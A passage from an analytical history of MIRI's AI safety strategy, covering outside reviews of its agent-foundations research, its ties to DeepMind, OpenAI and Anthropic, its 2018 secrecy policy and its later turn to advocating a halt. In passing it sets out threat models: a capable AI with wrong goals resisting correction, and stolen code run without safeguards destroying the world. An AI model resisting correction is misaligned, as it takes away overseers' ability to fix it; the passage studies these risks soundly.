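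Steinhardt returned to the subject in January 2014, in a conversation with Muehlhauser that MIRI (2014) published in paraphrase. He thought MIRI's main difficulty with other researchers was its distance from them in culture and communication style, more than the length of its arguments. He would have started from points they already accepted, such as the growing use of autonomous systems and the harm that badly engineered ones can do. Muehlhauser had once drafted a paper along these lines, "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but said some people were not excited by that framing.

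### What happened to nanotechnology

Yudkowsky said that much of his strategy came from one example: "Foresight tried academic engagement and it didn't work." The Foresight Institute, co-founded by Eric Drexler, promotes nanotechnology. Drexler had proposed tiny machines that would build things molecule by molecule. The word "nanotechnology" became popular with governments and universities, but most of the money went to chemistry and materials science. Yudkowsky did not describe this history at the meeting, where the conversation turned to whether nanocomputers would overheat.

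Yudkowsky ranked threats from easiest to hardest to understand: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and AI. He thought governments could understand threats up to biotechnology, but not nanotechnology or AI. Karnofsky and Amodei were more hopeful. They mentioned the attention given to fears about the Large Hadron Collider and NASA's work on asteroids, and Amodei recalled that the US defence research agency DARPA had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns. According to MIRI's summary, both thought it was relatively easy to get people to rally usefully behind a safety issue, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard.

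The failure of one campaign is weak evidence about another, especially when the technologies develop so differently. Drexler's machines stayed hypothetical, so their dangers were easy to dismiss, whereas AI systems visibly improved every year. In January 2015, fifteen months after the discussion, the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, brought AI researchers and people worried about AI together at a conference in Puerto Rico. Soares, who became MIRI's executive director that June, gave the conference much of the credit for a "huge wave of interest" since Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out the year before. The institute was about to award research grants, and he expected that many people would soon be working on long-term safety.

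By August, Soares was sharing a stage with Elon Musk, Bostrom and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook. Karnofsky and Amodei had been right that people would rally. Yudkowsky's example still fits part of what followed, because safety became a field in which most people worked on something other than its founders' theory.

### The technical agenda

At the end of 2014, MIRI published a technical research agenda by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. They wrote mainly for scientists and called a system "aligned with human interests" instead of "Friendly." They asked how to make an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals, and how to make sure the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. They believed the first question had produced the most problems that people could already work on, and they described several. One reader, who had found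 the old talk of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI silly, wrote that MIRI had become better at communicating.

Soares wanted more contact with mainstream academia. When someone asked in June 2015 how MIRI dealt with important AI researchers who disagreed with it, he said the default was to publish papers, attend conferences, and talk to people in person when they were in town. The research team had three members, with a fourth due in August. He measured progress by counting things like papers, conferences, workshop participants, and outsiders who had produced a technical result. Apart from a joke about the number of Friendly AIs produced, his list included no measure of whether anyone building AI had used the work.

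Soares gave a partial answer when another participant asked how MIRI would make its research relevant to future developers without a working AI to test it on. He compared MIRI to Andrey Kolmogorov, who made probability theory rigorous in the 1930s. Kolmogorov could not have said how future users would apply his theory until he had worked out what "probability" meant. Likewise, nobody knew how to write a program that would reliably pursue a goal as simple as making as much diamond as possible, even with unlimited computing power.

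The comparison with Kolmogorov is fair as a defence of basic research, but his readers could take up probability at any time in the following century, whereas MIRI's results had to reach one particular group before it finished its AI. MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (August 2015) described the organisation's work as early progress that other groups could build on and integrate into AI systems, and compared this to saving a little each month for a child's education.

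### What the reviewers thought

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that had grown out of GiveWell and that Karnofsky now ran, gave the mathematics its most thorough outside examination. It asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months, all in agent foundations. Four were about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what you already know but would take too long to work out. For example, someone who has not calculated a distant digit of pi can sensibly give each possible digit a one in ten chance. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about computations similar to its own.

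Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah took part as technical advisers. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student, who did not see the fifth result because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research and why it might matter. MIRI had earlier cited his papers as examples of mathematical research on Friendly AI, so he was not a hostile reader.

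Most reviewers found the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive. The exception was the paper on systems that reason about themselves, which one reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy judged the five results to be about what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. The advisers generally did not think solving MIRI's problems would be crucial to reducing the risks. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if people developed transformative AI within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. Ten years later, all the leading systems are built with deep learning.

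MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, the reviewers probably would not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If so, the reviews are weak evidence about the quality of the mathematics but good evidence that publication was a poor way to spread it, because MIRI could not have long conversations with every researcher a future AI project might hire.

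Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. Some avoided safety research for fear of being associated with MIRI. In those cases, MIRI's efforts at influence had made step 3 harder for other safety work as well as for its own theory.

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year, mainly because it was unsure of its assessment, valued MIRI's early explanation of the problem, and wanted more people in the field with different approaches. MIRI (2016) still announced this as its largest grant to date.

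In 2017 Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI to $3.75 million over three years, which multiplied MIRI's yearly grant by two and a half. It did so partly because a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written a very positive review of logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and others at MIRI had developed for handling logical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's research. Most of its advisers' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical, but it now thought the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. This is how step 3 of the route was supposed to work, although the reviewer's enthusiasm brought MIRI money and did not put the method into an AI system.

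### Dewey's estimate and MIRI's answer

Dewey explained his doubts at greater length in 2017. He estimated that if agent foundations matured and people did little other safety research, there was about a 20 per cent chance that it would significantly help developers when they could first build advanced AI. He lowered this to about 10 per cent because he expected other research to provide the same help. Suppose, for illustration, that MIRI had a 50 per cent chance of finishing the theory in time, and that a leading project that could benefit from it had a one in three chance of adopting it. The chance that the theory makes the critical AI safer is then 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.33, or less than 2 per cent.

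His main reason was that he could find no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a working AI. AIXI, which was very close to MIRI's approach, had not done so, although two accomplished researchers told him it was a useful source of inspiration. He also thought a very promising theory would have attracted more supporters among AI researchers.

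Dewey considered whether MIRI's unusual style explained its lack of support. He thought it probably did in philosophy, where the profession mostly ignored MIRI's work on decision theory even though the few philosophers he knew who had seriously examined it thought well of it. AI researchers, however, had examined the agent foundations papers and remained unconvinced, and their reviews seemed thoughtful and accurate. They had also taken up other problems that MIRI had helped to raise, such as how an AI can learn people's values and how to build one that accepts correction. Russell, for example, had made value alignment a central theme of his work. This is good evidence that AI researchers could listen to MIRI and still reject this particular theory.

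Dewey's preferred alternative, which drew heavily on Christiano, was to train AIs to reason and decide in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Christiano argued that even an AI that understood people only vaguely could tell that they would not approve of being killed. He pictured the right behaviour at the centre of a large "crater" of good-enough behaviours, such as asking the user what to do, which all lead back towards it. Yudkowsky's comparison with a misdialled phone number implies that there is no crater. Much of the disagreement about whether developers need the theory is about which picture is right.

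Soares answered that he did not expect a safe AI to be completely free of bugs, and that a design with a serious flaw would most likely fail to work. He worried more about early decisions that look small but that nobody can reverse. His example was the choice in the early 1970s to mark the end of text in the C programming language with a special character instead of recording its length, which was still causing security holes decades later. He thought AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas the field already had. He hoped agent foundations would be useful in the way Bayes's theorem had been, by showing developers what they were trying to approximate.

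Both men could cite history to support their views, but neither had a test that would settle the question soon. Dewey was sympathetic, had spent more than 100 hours on the subject and talked to MIRI throughout, and still thought developers would probably not need the theory. His view suggested that influencing developers would be hard, since a busy engineer at an AI company was unlikely to be easier to persuade.

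### DeepMind

MIRI's people had a much greater effect through introductions and conversation than through publication. In 2010 Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman were looking for money to start DeepMind, a company that would build AGI. According to millicosm's *Book Review* of Mallaby's history of the company, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel.

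*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on interviews with more than 80 people, also reports that Yudkowsky made the introduction. In it, Hassabis says he spent a year preparing for a party at Thiel's house in San Francisco, where he planned to use their shared love of chess to get Thiel's attention. Thiel and his firm agreed to invest £1.4 million, making him DeepMind's first major investor. Tallinn, who had argued with Karnofsky about takeoff in 2011, invested in later rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

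So the Institute had some of the access that step 4 requires, at the top of a company that came to lead the field. Legg had also worked on theory. According to TEDAI's speaker biography, *Shane Legg*, his doctoral thesis proposed a formal definition of machine intelligence and won a prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute, apparently a sister organisation. He is now DeepMind's chief AGI scientist and leads its technical safety team.

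Metz and colleagues write that DeepMind's founders believed their understanding of AI's risks made them uniquely suited to protecting the world. When Google bought the company for $650 million, the founders insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. They turned down a better personal offer from Facebook, which would not accept these conditions. But they built DeepMind around neural networks that learned to play Atari games, and there is no sign that MIRI's mathematics shaped the design. Suleyman said their goal was to reduce the harms, not to stop or pause development.

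The conditions of sale were a way to influence a project without using any theory, but they gave the worried investors little control. Musk had bought a stake in DeepMind to stay close to the technology, and he lost it when Google took over. Although the ethics board held its first meeting next to his office at SpaceX in August 2015, he had no more say over the company.

### OpenAI

Musk came to worry about AI through DeepMind. Around 2012 he told Hassabis he planned to colonise Mars to escape dangers on Earth, and Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines might follow people there. Musk, who had not considered this, soon invested in DeepMind. In July 2015 he argued about AI with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who thought digital minds should compete with humans and the best should win. A few weeks later Musk had dinner with Sam Altman and several researchers, and by the end of the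 year they had founded OpenAI.

Yudkowsky also had readers at OpenAI. *How Thiel, Altman, and Yudkowsky Scripted a Self-Fulfilling Intelligence* (McGill, 2025) draws on a *Wired* extract from Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, which reports that Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had run a reading group on LessWrong at his previous company, Stripe, and that OpenAI researchers read the site. In 2023 Thiel reportedly warned Altman that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company to believe this stuff."

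Thiel was probably exaggerating. When OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman in November 2023, so many employees threatened to leave with him that the board gave way within five days. The board said it acted because it could not trust Altman, so the episode is only indirect evidence of what employees believed about AI risk. Even if Thiel was right, the "stuff" was the belief that AI might be catastrophic, and many OpenAI researchers held that belief while training ever larger language models whose inner workings they did not understand.

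### Anthropic

Amodei's career is the closest thing to a direct link between MIRI's discussions and a leading project. He argued with Yudkowsky in 2013, advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI's papers in 2016, and led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI. He was unhappy with OpenAI's commercial deal with Microsoft, and he and others left after failing to persuade the board to remove Altman. In 2021 about 15 of them started Anthropic. Metz and colleagues write that the plan was to build AI with very tight controls, the way it was thought best by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Olah, another of Open Philanthropy's four advisers on MIRI's papers, was also a co-founder.

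Amodei had heard Yudkowsky argue for the theory for most of a day, and later helped review its best results. Open Philanthropy published the reviews anonymously, so outsiders cannot tell which comments were his. His company nevertheless builds large neural networks, trains them with human and automated feedback, and tries to understand them afterwards. This is much closer to the position he defended in 2013 than to Yudkowsky's.

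It is also not clear that his concern about AI came from MIRI. He already knew Karnofsky and had ties to effective altruism, a movement that MIRI had helped to interest in AI but did not control. The 2013 discussion shows that he took the subject seriously by then, but not who had persuaded him.

These people did share a method, but it came from machine learning, as Karnofsky and Steinhardt might have predicted in 2013. In 2017 Christiano, Legg and Amodei were among six researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who published a way of training an AI from people's choices between pairs of its behaviours. Companies later made this kind of training a standard part of preparing language models for the public. All three had had dealings with the Institute, and Christiano had worked on its mathematics. Their method was meant to solve a problem that the Institute had been among the first to describe, but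 it uses none of the Institute's theory.

### Did the influence speed AI up?

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many in his circle interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing a critic who thought OpenAI should not exist, so the ranking deserves little weight. But he knew firsthand why he and his colleagues had founded OpenAI, and independent accounts support what he said about DeepMind.

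It is harder to say how much time this saved. Hassabis had prepared for a year to meet Thiel and might have reached him, or another investor, without Yudkowsky. The larger sums came later and for other reasons. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto showed that a neural network could recognise common objects with surprising accuracy, and the bidding among Google, Microsoft and Baidu to hire them reached $44 million. The Institute had no part in Hinton's work. The companies would have invested heavily in neural networks anyway, though perhaps there would not have been two laboratories that had aimed at general intelligence from the start.

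Concern about risk seems to have contributed to the founding of new AI projects. A person who becomes convinced that the first powerful AI will decide the future, and that the people building it are careless, has a reason to build it first. The Institute had reasoned this way about itself. Hassabis, Musk and Amodei each helped start a new project partly for this reason, and in the race model more competitors usually mean more danger. It was easier to persuade people of the Institute's first point, that AI matters enormously, than to persuade them that nobody should build it without a theory that did not yet exist.

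MIRI had considered whether its work might speed up AI, but its concern was with its mathematical research. In June 2015 Wei Dai asked Soares how he knew that MIRI's published ideas would not help others build unsafe AI. Soares accepted that a good theory of logical uncertainty would probably shorten the time to advanced AI. He said he would rather have 10 years and systems built on solid foundations than 20 years made up of 19 years of hacks and one of patches. Because he expected disaster by default, he thought the research would create some good outcomes and only bring some bad ones forward, which he considered a fair trade.

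That trade depends on somebody using the foundations, and almost nobody did, so the mathematics probably neither shortened the time to advanced AI nor made the result safer. Soares left the introductions and arguments out of the calculation, but they did affect who built AI and when. They had real benefits, since people who worried about AI early now run safety teams and have made it normal for companies to study the problem. But nothing obliged those people to adopt the theory along with the concern, and the leading companies did not.

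## Why did MIRI stop publishing, and which project was the private work for?

In 2015 Soares accepted that MIRI's published mathematics might bring unsafe AI a little sooner, and he thought the trade was fair. In 2018 he announced that MIRI would keep most of its new results private. The reason was a worry, older than both decisions, that a theory of how to build a safe AI is largely a theory of how to build an AI.

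### Ninety per cent of the work

In Open Philanthropy's transcript of the October 2013 discussion, Yudkowsky described the 90 per cent of Friendly AI that is not about goals as "building the AI to an unusually rigorous standard". A project that cared nothing for human values could take that 90 per cent from a finished, published theory and add any goal it liked. Muehlhauser expected that "somebody will do that". He thought the group disagreed about how much of the problem researchers could tackle in public, since nobody at the table opposed talking to academics.

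Yudkowsky worried about the five years before everybody knows how to build a Friendly AI. An open field would publish as it went along, and if a careless AI is easier to build than a rigorous one, the field's papers would be enough to build the careless version some years earlier.

Openness thus raises both the chance that the critical project has the theory and the chance that a careless project becomes the critical one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that if the theorists publish, a careful project has a 20 per cent chance of building the critical AI and a 60 per cent chance of having the theory when it does. The chance of a good result is then 0.20 × 0.60, or 12 per cent. Suppose also that secrecy doubles the careful project's chance of winning to 40 per cent. If the theorists have a 10 per cent chance of getting the theory to that project privately, the chance of a good result falls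 to 4 per cent. If they have an 80 per cent chance, it rises to 32 per cent. Secrecy can therefore be the better policy, but only if the theorists are likely enough to get the theory to the careful project, which in this example means a chance above 30 per cent.

Karnofsky thought publication was less dangerous than this. He said that people had sometimes recognised a technology as dangerous and agreed not to do certain things with it until everyone was ready, often with a government taking control. He hypothesised that serious cooperation usually follows once people see the danger, and suggested checking this against historical cases. He planned to convince AI researchers that the problem was real, that they should be careful, and that they should work on it, all at the same time. If that succeeded, the published theory would help fewer careless projects.

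Yudkowsky answered with the example of Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Szilard had to persuade a reluctant Fermi and then get Einstein to send a letter before President Roosevelt paid attention, and Yudkowsky doubted that a president would act on such a letter today. Amodei mentioned the geneticist George Church, whose proposals had won $100 million from President Obama, though Amodei conceded that Church had done more than write one letter. Yudkowsky could imagine prominent AI researchers getting similar funding for AI to fight terrorists, but less easily for Friendly AI.

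Szilard's story doesn't support Karnofsky's hypothesis very well either, because the government that listened to him went on to build the bomb. One group's secrecy also protects only the results that other groups can't find for themselves. When Szilard urged other physicists in 1939 to keep their results on chain reactions secret, a group in Paris published anyway.

### Which kinds of openness

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, treated openness as several separate choices. He thought openness about safety techniques and an organisation's goals was plausibly good. Openness about source code, scientific ideas and perhaps capabilities could bring rivals closer together around the time advanced AI arrives, so that any project that delayed for safety would lose. For example, a project with a six-month lead would fall behind if safety work delayed it by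 twelve months. But openness also makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, thought people were right to fear concentrated power over AGI, and noted that safety researchers disagreed about openness.

These categories do not settle MIRI's case, because if Yudkowsky was right about the 90 per cent, the same paper could count as both safety technique and AI science. Bostrom also thought a charitable funder would plausibly speed up progress more by publishing results than by keeping them private, at least if the research was theoretical, and MIRI was a charity doing theoretical research.

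*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described two ways the theory might turn out. It might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds so that rounding errors cannot grow unnoticed. Interval arithmetic makes calculations more trustworthy but never faster, so a theory like it could safely be published widely, which would be the best way to get builders to adopt it. Or the theory might resemble probability theory, which was central to discovering the machine learning methods that can pick out photographs of cats, though it cannot do so itself. Publishing a theory like that might start new lines of research into more powerful AI.

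Soares thought nobody could tell in advance which kind MIRI would produce, since an idea's consequences may take years to appear. He conceded that the danger would be smaller if deep learning was already close to AGI, because MIRI's ideas would then have no time to influence how people built it. But people at MIRI disagreed too much about timing for him to rely on this.

### The change in 2017

MIRI's leaders had by then come to expect AGI sooner. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI laboratory now named AGI as their goal, money and talent were flowing into the field, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had beaten the best human players without any great conceptual advance. MIRI's researchers disagreed about the date. Their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not be built by 2035, but on average they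 thought its arrival by then moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier.

Shorter timelines made it more likely that the critical project already existed, because fewer important new projects would appear before AGI. MIRI therefore cut back its general outreach to AI researchers and concentrated on people it knew at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain. It also had a joint research project with DeepMind. When it announced these changes, MIRI said that its exploratory new research would stay private at least until late 2017. It wanted to avoid hastening AGI and to spare its researchers from having to weigh the dangers of every result.

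That December, MIRI (2017) set out its whole strategy by reasoning backwards from a good future. It argued that humanity would need time to decide what it wanted, and would get that time only if somebody ended the period in which any project's AI might cause a catastrophe. MIRI thought the most likely way to do this was to build a minimal aligned AI, a system with only the abilities needed for a few science and engineering tasks that would end that period. MIRI now used "aligned" instead of "Friendly", and its goal was less ambitious than before.

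The builders of the first critical AI would have to understand how every part of their system solved its problems, so AI developers would have to choose designs that allowed this. MIRI's research was supposed to help them choose. The builders would also have to be a strategically adequate project, MIRI's term for a project with the security, motives and understanding needed to build a critical AI safely, and with enough of a lead to spend time on safety. MIRI did not believe any such project existed.

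### Six tests for a project

Yudkowsky had drawn up the tests a month earlier. An AI researcher had heard him complain that "there is no good guy group in AGI" and asked him to describe a good project. MIRI released his reply in May 2022 as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. For each dimension, he described several levels of performance, starting with a token effort.

| Dimension | A token effort | Adequate |
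|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody in power opposes the very idea of alignment or wants an AGI in every household | The whole chain of command, including the board, understands the danger, and would not object if the technical leaders were ready to erase the disks to stop the board from releasing the AI |
| Research closure | Staff accept that some colleagues keep secrets | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and people see only what they need |
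| Operational security | Strangers cannot wander through the building | Major governments cannot quietly steal the code without an unusual effort, and the code runs under guard on machines with no outside connection |
| Common good commitment | Nobody talks openly about how good a dictatorship would be with themselves in charge | The leaders are committed to something like coherent extrapolated volition in the long run, and put not destroying humanity first in the short run |
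| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely understand that an AI will not automatically do what the boss wants | A technical leader who can devise deep new safety measures has practically unlimited authority, and everyone expects the work to be terribly hard |
| Resources | The project has enough money, researchers and computers to attract more | The project is two years ahead of everyone else |

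Most of the secrecy follows from one scenario. Yudkowsky expected the project to spend at least a year with an AI that it could not yet use safely. During that time, anyone who stole the code could remove the safeguards, run the AI at full power and destroy the world. He also guessed that leaked ideas alone would let a rival build an unsafe AI with a tenth of the labour. A group of 100 careless researchers who would otherwise need ten years could then finish in one, about as long as the careful project would spend on safety.

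He asked for commitment to the common good because he expected control of the first AI to stay with a few people. That AI would be too weak to defend the world against a true superintelligence, so its operators would have to stop everyone else from building one. This would give them a veto over every later decision about advanced AI, including whether to extend rights to digital minds.

Yudkowsky did not want a government to supply the missing security, because any organisation with military-grade protection would probably have commanders he did not trust. He thought a wiser civilisation would have built a single worldwide project, like the Manhattan Project, but he advised against trying to start one because on this Earth it would only become a worse competitor.

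He judged two existing companies by these tests. DeepMind was the obvious candidate for adequate resources, and he thought it might have a chance if it created a closed, secure group with trustworthy leaders and somehow gave that group the alignment mindset. He considered OpenAI further behind in several ways. It was doing better safety research, but as far as he knew, none of it would apply to a serious AGI. He thought neither company was close to adequate on alignment mindset, which he considered the hardest of the six because people who lack it cannot recognise it in others. He blamed Musk, who had reportedly wanted to publish even superhuman AI as open source, for ruining Hassabis's attempt to build a commanding lead.

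Yudkowsky wrote that with a lot of money, he might start by founding a separate organisation with the OpenAI researchers who could pass screening. Amodei and his colleagues did something broadly similar when they left OpenAI to start Anthropic, which added another competitor near the front. Their departure also illustrates a reader's later objection to the six tests, that researchers can leave even the most secure project and take what they have learned to a rival.

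Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could write down an alignment scheme that a brilliant programmer with ordinary caution could follow successfully. Some of the scheme's deep ideas would turn out to be wrong or missing, and somebody on the project would have to notice before a disaster and think of new ones. He said this "essentially has to go through trusting me or Nate Soares", though he would not entirely rule out a project with Christiano in technical command. If so, a project that wanted to use the theory would have to put one of a handful of named people in charge of its most important work. That is much more to ask of Google or OpenAI than a change of design, and I see no reason to think either would have agreed.

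### Nondisclosed by default

In November 2018, Soares described part of MIRI's new research as a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" that would be transparent and possible to align from the start. These were meant as an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by adjusting it step by step to reduce its errors. The researchers wrote much of their code in the programming language Haskell and used it to test their ideas quickly. They were not trying to match the speed or efficiency of ordinary machine learning, and Soares said that their methods would not be classifying images any time soon.

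He wanted "deconfusion", which meant getting people to the point where they could think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. He illustrated it with the history of electromagnetism. Michael Faraday understood a great deal intuitively but could pass it on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes. James Clerk Maxwell read them and reduced the subject to a few equations that anyone with the training could use.

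MIRI had been withholding more and more results since early 2017, and Soares now made this the default. Under the nondisclosed-by-default policy, MIRI would keep results private unless it chose to release them, usually for a specific expected benefit to safety. Soares compared publishing MIRI's current notes to circulating Faraday's, since the ideas were still half-formed. He thought explaining them to a wide audience took time that the researchers could spend on new ideas, and the audience gained little. AI developers were not using logical induction, and people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had written them.

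The policy was also supposed to help the researchers think. Soares reported that he and others had been shying away from ideas when they had not worked out whether those ideas could help make AI more powerful. Good ideas about alignment are often closely related to ideas about capability, so they were avoiding many of the ideas they most needed to explore. MIRI had tried closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group, and researchers said they thought more freely there. These were the researchers' own impressions, and a group can feel more creative without producing better results. One outside reader, in *On MIRI's New Research Directions*, found the decision "quite sensible" because of the value of focus.

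Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, to get outside criticism, and to raise money from donors who could not see the work. Keeping secrets would be a burden, and researchers elsewhere would be unable to build on its results. Bostrom had pointed out that able young researchers especially like to work where they can publish, because publishing builds their reputation. MIRI had put off the policy for years because of drawbacks like these, but by 2018 it could bear them. Other people had taken up outreach since the Puerto Rico conference, and MIRI (2018) reported raising $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times as much as the year before. About 42 per cent of that came in cryptocurrency during a boom.

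### Who would have received the results?

Soares did not intend the research to stay private forever. He hoped MIRI could resolve enough of the confusion in time to "port the understanding to those who will need it". MIRI could decide case by case whether to share a result with the public, with other closed research groups, or with groups strongly committed to security and the common good. He was not keen to push unfinished ideas on anyone unless a project with the right commitments, a security mindset and a strong interest in the subject approached MIRI.

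In December 2017 MIRI had said that it wanted to share its insights with leading and up-and-coming developers, including DeepMind and OpenAI, and that it was generally on good terms with them. But by Yudkowsky's tests, neither company was a safe recipient. His rule was that when a secure project joins a less secure one, the combination is only as secure as the weaker partner. Sharing the private results with either company would have given them to an organisation whose leaders, by his account, did not understand the danger well enough.

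In Yudkowsky's opinion, MIRI came closest to passing the tests of closure and mindset, but it spent about $2.1 million in 2017 and could not have matched DeepMind's resources. A new organisation of carefully chosen people would have had the same problem at first. So the private work was for a project that did not yet exist, and MIRI's plan did not include creating one. In the invented example, secrecy made sense only if the work had at least a 30 per cent chance of reaching a careful project, which is impossible if no careful project is in the race.

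The policy also created a timing problem. MIRI expected most AI designs to need "long, multi-year delays" before anyone could make them safe after the fact, and it hoped for a lead of about two years. A project would therefore need the new foundations while it was still choosing its methods, but the policy held results back until MIRI understood them better. Soares acknowledged that late release leaves other people less time to build on a result, though he judged that secrecy would speed up the work overall. He did not explain why a company winning with gradient descent would abandon it for a method that made no attempt to compete on speed.

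Meanwhile, MIRI was doing less of the research that fitted what the companies were building. In 2017 it cut back its separate agenda on aligning advanced machine learning systems because the problems seemed less tractable, and the researchers working on them left for other projects. Soares wanted to concentrate elsewhere because he thought an AGI built on principles like those then in use would be too opaque to align in practice, even after great progress on its reliability. That position is consistent, but it depended on a new approach succeeding before the existing one reached AGI, and MIRI had just concluded that there was probably less time than it had thought.

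### How could outsiders judge the work?

Donors could see very little of MIRI's research, and Soares conceded that people mostly had to judge it by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, wrote that without the idea of deconfusion, most of MIRI's efforts would strike her as "inane". She mentioned that MIRI had anxiously checked whether logical induction was dangerous before publishing it, although it contained only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. Outsiders had little hope of assessing the unpublished work when even a board member needed a special concept to see the point of what MIRI had published.

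Donors kept funding MIRI after it stopped publishing. MIRI (2019) asked for another $1 million and said that donors had helped it double its research team in two years. In 2020 it spent slightly more than $7.4 million, about three and a half times its spending in 2017, though part of the 2020 total was the cost of moving staff during the pandemic. About two thirds of the support it listed for 2020 came from Open Philanthropy. In effect, supporters were now judging the researchers and their past record instead of their new results.

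MIRI could have arranged private review, as it had to some extent for its one confidential result in 2016. A small panel bound to confidentiality would have added little risk of leaks. Its review would have given any future developer a reason to trust the theory, since the developer's engineers would have had no published criticism to consult and no time to check years of private work. Soares mentioned the loss of outside feedback as a drawback that MIRI would probably have to accept in full.

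### "Largely failed"

In late 2019 MIRI described its progress on the new research as steady, though it was disappointed by the concrete results. A year later it stopped treating the work as its main effort. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep focusing on it. They thought they were moving too slowly to finish before AGI arrived. He and others still had some hope for the underlying theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved on to new experiments. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported "less concrete progress than we expected".

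Soares could not tell whether MIRI had carried out the research badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the theory was flawed. That is the most important question for anyone else considering this approach, and secrecy made it hard to answer. When a failure is published, other people can look for the mistake, or at least avoid repeating it. Here they had only MIRI's own verdict, though MIRI had no obvious reason to exaggerate a failure.

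The plan therefore failed before anyone could test whether a leading project would adopt the research, and no such project had met MIRI's conditions. After the project ended, MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most alignment proposals in the field and did not expect their own next attempts to resemble them.

MIRI became more open about its strategy. When it released the six tests in 2022, Rob Bensinger, who worked on its communications, explained in the comments under Yudkowsky's document that MIRI had wanted to publish something like it for years but had never been happy with a revised version. MIRI was now less sure of the best way forward and thought candid discussion in a larger community was more likely to help. Yudkowsky and Soares also had more time to explain their views because they were no longer concentrating on alignment research. Bensinger hoped that hundreds of people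 would try hundreds of approaches, and said that MIRI would try to get funding for any with "a shred of hope". This was nearly the reverse of the reasoning behind the 2018 policy, which had relied on a small group working undisturbed. About two years later, MIRI (2024) announced that it was putting policy and public communication first.

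## How is such theory expected to reach AI developers now that several companies share the frontier?

MIRI no longer expects to get a finished theory to AI companies in time. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, ranked an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI as its first objective, public communication in support of that agreement second, and research third. He had become more pessimistic that technical work would succeed unless policy gave the field more time. In a poll the previous autumn, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI.

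Bourgon did not think a halt was likely either. He wrote that such policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work. MIRI had lost hope in a technical solution, while politicians and the public had responded to warnings about extinction better than it expected. If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. One person at MIRI disagreed, and expected influencing decision-makers at the companies to achieve more in the next one to three years than regulation would.

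MIRI also stopped supporting agent foundations. In the comments on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, a reader asked why anyone who wanted a pause would not fund the research that the pause was for. The person who replied said that MIRI's leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, but was still glad that it existed.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made the case for stopping to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its central claim, according to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn*, is that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues more briefly that developers can train a network until it behaves well but cannot choose or check the goals that form inside it. A capable AI with the wrong goals would then resist correction,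 as in the Gandhi argument from the Friendly AI years, which MIRI now uses as a reason not to build. MIRI's research leadership put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not act aggressively.

Kraus (2025) reviewed the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and was not convinced that it settles the matter. But a government would not need to be as confident as MIRI to want a halt, because even a 9 per cent risk of extinction is far more than governments usually accept.

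### What a halt would change

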